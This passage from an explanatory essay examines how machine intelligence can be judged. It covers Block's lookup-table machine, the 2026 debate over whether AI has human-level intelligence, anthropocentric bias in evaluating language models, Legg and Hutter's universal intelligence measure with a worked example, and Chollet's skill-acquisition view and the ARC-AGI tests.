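| It is enough | 50% | 20% |

In the middle case, the system's success also raises the probability that search is enough, from 10% to about 34%. So the observer has reason to trust the test less as soon as the machine passes it, even before anyone explains how the program works. This may be part of what happened to Hofstadter.

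### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a stored list of every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would pass a Turing test of that length, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers belonged to the people who wrote the list. If he is right, two systems can behave identically even though only one is intelligent.

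The usual reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Even with only 100 sensible things to say at each turn, a 40-turn conversation could go in 10⁸⁰ different ways, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real machine that converses well must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin defends a version of Block's argument in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He answers that the size of the system in Block's example doesn't matter, because the example concerns what we mean by intelligence. Once we accept that some unintelligent system could produce the behaviour, how small it could be remains an open question. Maudlin adds that large language models show it need not be bigger than the universe. But that assumes language models are unintelligent,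 which his opponents dispute.

Block's example shows that intelligence can't consist only in giving the right answers. The reply about size shows that right answers can still be strong evidence of intelligence, because hardly any machine that could exist would get through a long, unrestricted conversation from a stored list. Someone could hold without contradiction that anything that talks that well is intelligent, however it works, but they would find it hard to explain what was wrong with the student who had seen the questions.

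Much smaller versions of Block's list do exist. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus complain in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that developers increasingly train systems on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) or on material that closely resembles them. A high score may then reflect familiarity with the questions. An examiner can check by writing new questions after training has finished, just as the teacher could set her student a different exam.

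The same check applies to the claim that a chess program wins by trying everything. Minsky pointed out that blind search, given enough time, would solve any problem whose solution it could recognise, but that chess has about 10¹²⁰ paths. A computer made of every particle in the galaxy would still take impossibly long to search them. Deep Blue therefore also needed a good way to judge positions it could not follow to the end, so saying "it only searches" leaves out part of how it won.

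### The critic who is never satisfied

Finding a new weakness in every test can also protect a belief from all evidence. A critic might say that a machine would have to win at chess, then at Go, then write a good essay. After each success he examines the method and says the task didn't require intelligence after all. Any one of these revisions may be sound, but after the third he should expect a fourth. If he already expects to explain away the next success, then under the rule for updating odds he can't promise that it will make him 93% sure, and he should say now that it would prove little.

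That would be an honest position, but he would then have to say what result would prove more. If no result could, he isn't reporting a discovery about machines. Rapaport notes that a 1958 edition of Merriam-Webster's dictionary defined "machine" in a way that made machines unintelligent. Someone who uses the word in that sense can call a machine unintelligent without examining it. *Normality and the Turing Test* raises the related worry that researchers may be changing what they mean by intelligence while they try to model it, in which case nobody can say whether they are getting closer.

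People who withdraw the word "intelligent" whenever they understand a process would have to withdraw it from humans too if human thought were explained. Krašovec answers the claim that AlphaGo only does statistics by saying that Lee Sedol's brain only fired billions of neurons. Minsky expected an intelligent machine to need many different methods, arranged in layers, and thought that plain step-by-step improvement in one layer might sometimes look like a flash of insight in another. Neuroscientists may one day find that human insight also consists of small steps, none of which is intelligent by itself. Most people would then probably accept that intelligence can be built from unintelligent parts, rather than conclude that Einstein was unintelligent. If it can, finding such parts in a machine doesn't show that the machine lacks intelligence.

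The explanations differ, though, in what they let us predict. If we learn that a student memorised the answers, we expect him to fail a new exam, but learning that his brain consists of neurons gives us no reason to expect him to fail. An explanation of how a machine works is a good reason to withdraw the word "intelligent" when it lets us predict the limits of the machine's ability.

### The 2026 dispute over human-level intelligence

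In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that it does. They are two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. They start from a common informal definition, by which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They argue that we infer other people's understanding from their words and actions, without looking inside their heads, and that we should judge machines in the same way.

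Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. According to Johnson's article for the University of California, the first covers basic literacy and adequate conversation, and the second covers gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues think that the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

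They also answer several objections. Language models don't set their own goals, but neither would an oracle that spoke only when asked and answered every question correctly, and people would still call it intelligent. The models have no bodies, but people would credit an alien who communicated only by radio with intelligence. The models learn from far more data than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to learn plays no worse than one who took one year. This last reply won't satisfy anyone who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, as the AI researcher François Chollet does.

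Maudlin rejects the comparison between judging machines and judging people. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but not if she knows that many people have been working hard to make things that look like fruit. In the same way, he says, it is relevant that a person answers with an ordinary human brain and that a large team of engineers built the machine, so taking this into account isn't bias. The chess example relies on the same reasoning, which is sound up to a point. But a shopper who suspects fakes can check by cutting the fruit open or tasting it. When another reader asked whether any performance could persuade him, Maudlin said that output alone never could. He would also want the machine to work in an "appropriately similar" way to us, but he does not say how similar it must be.

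In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we infer intelligence in people because we have no other explanation of their behaviour. We do have another explanation for language models, he says, because we know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. He concludes that to establish that a machine has general intelligence, we would need evidence that its known mechanism can't fully explain what it does.

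It is hard to see how any machine could meet this requirement, since a machine's mechanism produces everything it does. *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci's longer explanation of the letter, says that such evidence is possible in principle but gives no example. Also, "predicting the next piece of text" describes what engineers trained the system to do, but not what it has to work out to do it well. Following the argument may help it predict the next line of a correct proof, for example. And if we may infer human intelligence only because we can't yet explain human behaviour, we could no longer infer it once we had a complete neuroscience. Vannacci could answer that the concept of intelligence comes from humans, so nothing we learn about ourselves could show that we lack it. But then the difference between people and machines depends on where the word came from, and knowing the mechanism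 adds little.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues concentrate on what the systems can do. They argue that similar behaviour can come from different processes, and cite pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even ones they had never seen. They also describe an experiment in which language models often reached the same verdicts as people on the reliability of news sources. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgement, while the models usually remained confident.

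This is better evidence than a general description of the mechanism, because it identifies a situation in which the models do worse. The models' behaviour also revealed the difference, so the experiment supports harder behavioural tests, not the view that behaviour can't settle the matter. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object that models struggle with long tasks and rely on people to set up and correct their work. Those objections concern the systems of early 2026 and can go out of date quickly.

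They also accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard. They say "artificial general intelligence" originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that some people now use it for good scores on benchmarks. The philosopher Daniel Story finds a similar problem in his comment on the Daily Nous post. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but they call critics' demand for tasks that need a body biased towards humans. People who want to call a machine intelligent can therefore change the standard too, by making it easier to meet.

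*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the dispute, objects to the question and answers both yes and no, because human-level intelligence is a tangle of different abilities. That answer seems reasonable for a system that can solve olympiad problems but misjudges a news source. However, neither it nor a plain yes would help someone decide whether to rely on the system for a particular job.

### Signs that someone is learning

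The best sign that someone has learned from a machine's success is that they said beforehand what they would conclude from it, as Hofstadter did about chess. Quattrociocchi and colleagues rely partly on a 2007 definition of intelligence, which long predates the systems they criticise. A criterion added afterwards can still be right, because nobody can foresee every way of passing a test without the ability it was meant to measure. But the critic should write it down and keep to it, even if the next machine meets it.

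It also matters whether critics hold people to the same standard. Rapaport distinguishes "credulous" judges, who chat with a program and compare it with an ordinary person, from "incredulous" ones, often experts, who probe for weaknesses and compare it with an ideally intelligent human. The same program can pass with credulous judges and fail with incredulous ones, but most people would fail with incredulous judges too. For instance, a critic who says that a system isn't intelligent because it sometimes states falsehoods with confidence should consider that many people do the same.

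Judging people and machines by the same standard, however, takes more than counting errors. Chen and colleagues point out that people also have false memories and biases. One reader of Daily Nous replied that a human professor can say roughly where her knowledge is weak, while a language model's mistakes are much harder to foresee. If that is true of a given model, it is a fair reason to think less of the model, because we would also lose confidence in a professor who had no idea where her knowledge was weak.

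Finally, a good reason for withdrawing credit does not depend on who passed the test. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, whom Krašovec quotes, played down AlphaGo's success by pointing out that the rules of Go are fixed and formal. The rules were just as fixed when Lee Sedol was winning, and few people thought less of him for it. A critic who treats the two differently needs a further reason, such as that people who master Go can usually plan well in other situations, while AlphaGo can only play Go. Anyone can check both parts of that claim, and the critic would have to drop the objection if a later program planned well elsewhere.

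## Can machine intelligence be judged without taking humans as the standard?

A critic who wants to judge people and machines by the same standard has to choose that standard, and psychologists designed most available tests with people in mind. An anthropocentric criterion is a test of intelligence that takes human abilities, behaviour or mechanisms as the standard. Such tests are convenient because we know how people do on them, but they rely on assumptions that may not hold for a machine.

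Some of these assumptions can make a machine look more capable than it is. IQ tests, for example, are designed on the assumption that the person taking them isn't merely a collection of programs for answering IQ questions. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that someone could build such a machine. It might get a respectable score and be nearly useless at everything else. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* raises the same problem with medical licensing exams, since AI systems can memorise material or exploit shortcuts in ways the examiners didn't expect from people.

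Other assumptions count against the machine. Researchers who compare animals with people have been arguing about these for longer.

### Comparing animals with an idealised human

*Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (Buckner, 2013) describes a long dispute over whether chimpanzees have theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs or perceptions to others. Both sides agree that chimpanzees respond sensibly to what others can see when competing, but mostly fail to when cooperating. Some researchers think success in competition is enough to show theory of mind. Sceptics such as Daniel Povinelli require an ability to reason about mental states across very different situations, though Povinelli concedes that people rarely use this ability in everyday life.

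Buckner calls the sceptics' mistake anthropofabulation. The sceptics define a mental ability by human performance, and they also exaggerate how well humans perform. The exaggeration comes easily, because people invent careful reasons for things they did on a whim and remember events that never happened. Buckner claims that anthropofabulation makes a very demanding definition look like the obvious one, not that it always leads to the wrong conclusion about animals.

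Taking humans as the standard also makes unequal test conditions easier to overlook. In many experiments, children worked with other humans, used familiar materials and had a parent nearby, while captive chimpanzees worked with another species and used unfamiliar materials. If the children did better, these conditions may have helped them.

As a remedy, Buckner adapts a rule from the philosopher David Hume. Researchers should choose criteria they can apply fairly to both humans and animals, and be equally sceptical about both. They may still find an ability that people typically have and chimpanzees lack.

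In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, Buckner (2021) applies the same reasoning to deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo and language models. Critics say it needs far more experience than people do. AlphaGo learned from over 160,000 recorded games and then played more than 100 million against versions of itself, while Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that we undercount human experience. Human vision takes in at least ten images per second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets at least 6,000 views of what we would count as one example, and the brain may replay them many times during sleep.

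This reply is more convincing for toys than for Go. Counting board positions instead of games raises both totals, but AlphaGo still has about 2,000 times as much experience as Lee. To make up the difference, Lee's brain would need to have replayed every game about 2,000 times. Buckner thinks replay on that scale is possible, but for Go this is still a guess.

People may also demand too much of language models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against excusing people's grammatical slips as accidents while requiring near-perfect grammar from a model before crediting it with human-like knowledge of grammar.

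### When the test conditions cause the failure

A nervous student may fail an exam even though she knows the subject. Psychologists therefore distinguish performance, which is how well someone does on a test, from competence, which is what they could do under ideal conditions. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers readily apply this distinction to people but rarely to language models. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test, when something else about the test may have caused the failure.

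Hu and Frank tested whether models could tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". In one version, they asked the model which sentence was better and told it to answer 1 or 2. In the other, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. The second method often gave better results. A model can therefore be sensitive to grammar and still do badly when asked about it.

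A comparison with people can go wrong in a similar way. In one study, people did better than models at matching subjects and verbs in sentences with clauses inside other clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on more complicated sentences than the people had faced.

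Someone determined to defend a model could explain away any failure this way, so the explanation needs evidence. Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the model for it. Nanda and colleagues did this with a small network that learned a form of clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. They found that the network had already developed a general method, but that the many answers it had memorised interfered with its results on new problems until further training removed them.

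It is often unclear which skills count as part of the ability being tested. Language models do well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but worse when the letters follow an unfamiliar alphabetical order. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues attributed the errors to the counting that the new order requires, which the models do badly without a tool. An experimenter could give a model a counting tool and see whether the errors disappear. But someone who has to use the model without the tool gets the same wrong answers whichever explanation is correct.

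### When the machine does it differently

The other mistake Millière and Rathkopf describe is mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a machine lacks real competence because it doesn't solve a problem as people do. A language model might learn a general way of adding numbers that differs from the one children learn at school. If it correctly adds unfamiliar numbers of any length, it is competent at addition. A model that had only memorised a huge table of sums would not be, because it would fail on any sum outside the table.

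The mechanism still matters when it helps predict where a machine will fail, as with the student who had seen the exam questions. It is chauvinistic to treat a difference in mechanism as a failure in itself. Millière and Rathkopf also warn against building human biology into the definition of an ability. If reasoning required neurons by definition, no experiment could show that a computer reasons.

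### A measure without humans in it

Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence in a way that would apply to any system. They compared definitions by psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that acts, whether a person, an animal or a program. An environment is any situation that a computer could simulate, such as a game or a maze. After each action, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, and the rewards in one environment add up to at most 1.

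The agent's universal intelligence combines its results in all such environments:

universal intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × the agent's expected total reward

K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A row of a trillion zeros is long but not complex, because a very short program can print it. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

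Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer simple explanations. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. An examiner marks 10 as correct because its rule is simpler. An agent that expects simple rules will do well on average if simple environments count for more.

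The sum covers infinitely many environments, but three are enough to show how the weights work.

| Complexity K | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| Total | | | | 0.525 | 0.475 |

Agent A scores higher, although B does better in two of the three environments. If all three counted equally, B would win with an average reward of 0.57 to A's 0.43. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) reports the objection that the weights favour the very simplest problems too strongly. In this example, the simplest environment counts for more than the other two combined.

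### Which everyday criteria remain?

Legg and Hutter's measure still counts success, but it uses expected reward, so a lucky result doesn't raise the score. They imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each, "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note, and a sensible player soon says yes every time. At the thirteenth note, without warning, the man shoots whoever says yes. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive, but that wouldn't make him more intelligent.

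In Legg and Hutter's measure, beating rivals counts only in environments that reward it. Deep Blue would get a very low score because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue could do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that only records which actions have been rewarded, since that program can learn a little in almost any environment.

Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't count how fast an agent answers, because the agent and the environment take turns and the environment waits as long as necessary. It doesn't count the amount of computing either. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain wouldn't make us call it more intelligent than the person. John McCarthy might have objected, since he was unimpressed by Deep Blue partly because it needed so much computing. But learning quickly does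 raise an agent's score, because a slow learner misses rewards while it finds out what works.

Legg and Hutter's definition also doesn't require a machine to resemble humans. In a Turing test, a machine may have to fake typing errors or pretend to be slow at arithmetic. In one such contest, a judge mistook a human for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". Under Legg and Hutter's definition, knowledge can only help. Consciousness and understanding matter only if they change what the agent achieves, so Ned Block's imaginary machine, an impossibly large table of stored answers, would count as intelligent if it worked well enough. Legg and Hutter don't see this as a problem, although many people would consider it a good reason to reject the definition.

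### Why nobody can calculate the score

No general procedure can find K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, for every environment. To prove that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one, and we can't always tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. A tester also can't try infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter therefore offer a definition rather than a usable test, and suggest estimating the score from a large sample of environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) also describes the original measure as unsuitable for evaluating real systems directly.

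The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, which a human has to choose even though the formula doesn't mention humans. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but even two bits change a weight by a factor of four. If another language reversed the order of complexity in the example, giving the three environments K values of 3, 2 and 1, agent A's score would fall to 0.26 and B's would rise to 0.51. Legg and Hutter expect such effects to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the languages are simple. But they admit they have no elegant solution, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of language "highly nontrivial".

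An older test, José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, replaces K with a related measure that also accounts for running time and that a computer can calculate. People or machines continue sequences of letters, from easy ones such as "a, d, g, j" (complexity 9, answer "m") to harder ones of complexity 14. The test shows that a usable test can rest on a mathematical measure of difficulty. But it covers only one kind of problem, and Legg and Hutter object that the person or machine only has to predict, not act.

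### Learning new skills

François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, rather than how well it performs them, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026). Suppose two programs both win 90% of their games at a new board game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20,000. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, even though they now play equally well.

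Legg and Hutter's measure also favours the quicker learner, but only for what it learns during the test. A program that starts with knowledge of the game gets full credit for its rewards. Chollet argues that a measure must account for a system's prior knowledge and practice, because skill that comes from either is weaker evidence of intelligence.

The ARC-AGI tests put this definition into practice. In the earlier versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim. The designers choose tasks that people can solve without special training. The content of the tests therefore depends on human ability, and a machine that quickly learned things no person can learn would get no credit for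 it.

Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24% of a hidden set of ARC-AGI problems that people find easy. Newer systems may do much better.

A score can also depend on the software that connects a model to the test. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of unfamiliar games with the same software as every other model, and 95% when its maker adds a program that helps it keep track of what has happened so far. If we want to know whether the model can discover unfamiliar rules, trouble keeping track of information may be an auxiliary factor, and 95% may be closer to its real ability. The 60% score is the better measure of what the model can do without help from its maker's engineers. People also do better on a long puzzle when they are allowed to take notes, so we would want to know whether the people we compare with the machine could do so.

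Even a perfect score would not show how intelligent the model is by Chollet's definition, because the score doesn't measure how much the model practised similar games before the test.

### One system, several verdicts

Aguilera Briones shows how much the choice of definition matters. He asks whether six approaches support the claim that current AI systems have artificial general intelligence (AGI) because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

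| What the approach counts | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Level reached in both depth and breadth of ability | No |
| Match with an educated adult's profile of mental abilities | No |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | No |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Nothing, because the term is unhelpful | No yes-or-no answer |

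He did the scoring himself and used sources from 2024 and 2025, so some of the answers may already be out of date. His more lasting point is that these approaches measure different quantities. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived, as in the recent dispute over human-level intelligence, may therefore agree on every test result. He also recommends asking who wrote a definition, who would profit if it were met and who may change it later. A company's gain from its own definition is a reason to have someone else check the result, though it doesn't make the definition wrong.

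In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) hopes to end such disputes with one definition for people and machines. He follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in requiring a definition to be similar to the everyday concept, exact, fruitful for science and simple. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but too far from the everyday concept. After comparing six candidates, he defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions.

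This definition doesn't mention people, but someone has to decide what counts as a benefit, just as Legg and Hutter need someone to specify the rewards. The requirement of similarity also ties every definition to a word that people developed for judging one another. Carnap allowed some departure from everyday usage, as when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish because a narrower concept was more useful. A new definition of intelligence could likewise exclude quick answers or include very strange machines. But if it departed too far, it would no longer answer the question people were asking.

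### When humans are the right standard

A hospital that wants to replace its night receptionist with an AI system needs to know whether the system would do the job as well as the receptionist. The system's universal intelligence score would be of little help. If the shortest program describing the reception desk were 1,000 bits long, doing the job perfectly would add less than 10⁻³⁰¹ to that score. The hospital should compare the system with receptionists on calls like those the hospital receives.

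Human standards also suit questions about working with people. The receptionist's colleagues have to understand her messages and guess which of her notes need checking. Strange mistakes reduced parents' trust in the chatbot Dewey much more than understandable ones did, although the two kinds were equally useless. So a system whose mistakes resemble people's may be easier to supervise, even if it is no more intelligent.

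The standard should describe real people, however. Aguilera Briones notes that "better than the average human" leaves open which humans, which tasks and what conditions. If the hospital expects the system never to misspell a name, it should check how often its receptionists misspell names. If the receptionists can look up a doctor's number, the system should be able to as well, but the hospital has no reason to require it to find the number in the same way.

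For scientific questions, Millière and Rathkopf suggest starting from human abilities. Researchers have to begin with abilities they know, such as memory or reasoning by analogy, but they needn't require every intelligent system to have them in human form. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, also accept that human-based assumptions are often useful, but worry that relying on them, for example by testing models on benchmarks meant for humans, may keep researchers from exploring other possibilities.

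### What a profile can replace

A researcher can measure a machine's abilities separately, as Prunty and colleagues did with 18 abilities, instead of asking whether the machine is intelligent. For many practical decisions, a profile of these abilities can replace both an overall score and a comparison with a whole person. If a hospital knows that a system understands speech well but often loses track of long conversations, it can let the system transfer calls and leave complicated ones to staff, without having to decide whether the system is intelligent.

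Someone still has to draw up the list of abilities. Pigeons can find their way home over more than 100 kilometres, which few people could do without a map, but a list based on human psychology would probably leave this out. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, say that we wouldn't call an individual pigeon intelligent for this, because most members of its species can do it too. That reasoning is hard to apply to software, since every copy of a program has the same abilities.

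A profile doesn't rank two systems either, unless one is at least as good as the other at everything. In the example of agents A and B, the winner changed with the weights even though their results in the three environments stayed the same. A hospital can choose weights based on the work it needs done, but someone who asks which system is more intelligent in general has no particular job to base them on.

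Separate scores may also not show how abilities work together. A system that scores well on reading and on planning may still plan badly from something it has just read, so the hospital would also have to test the whole task.
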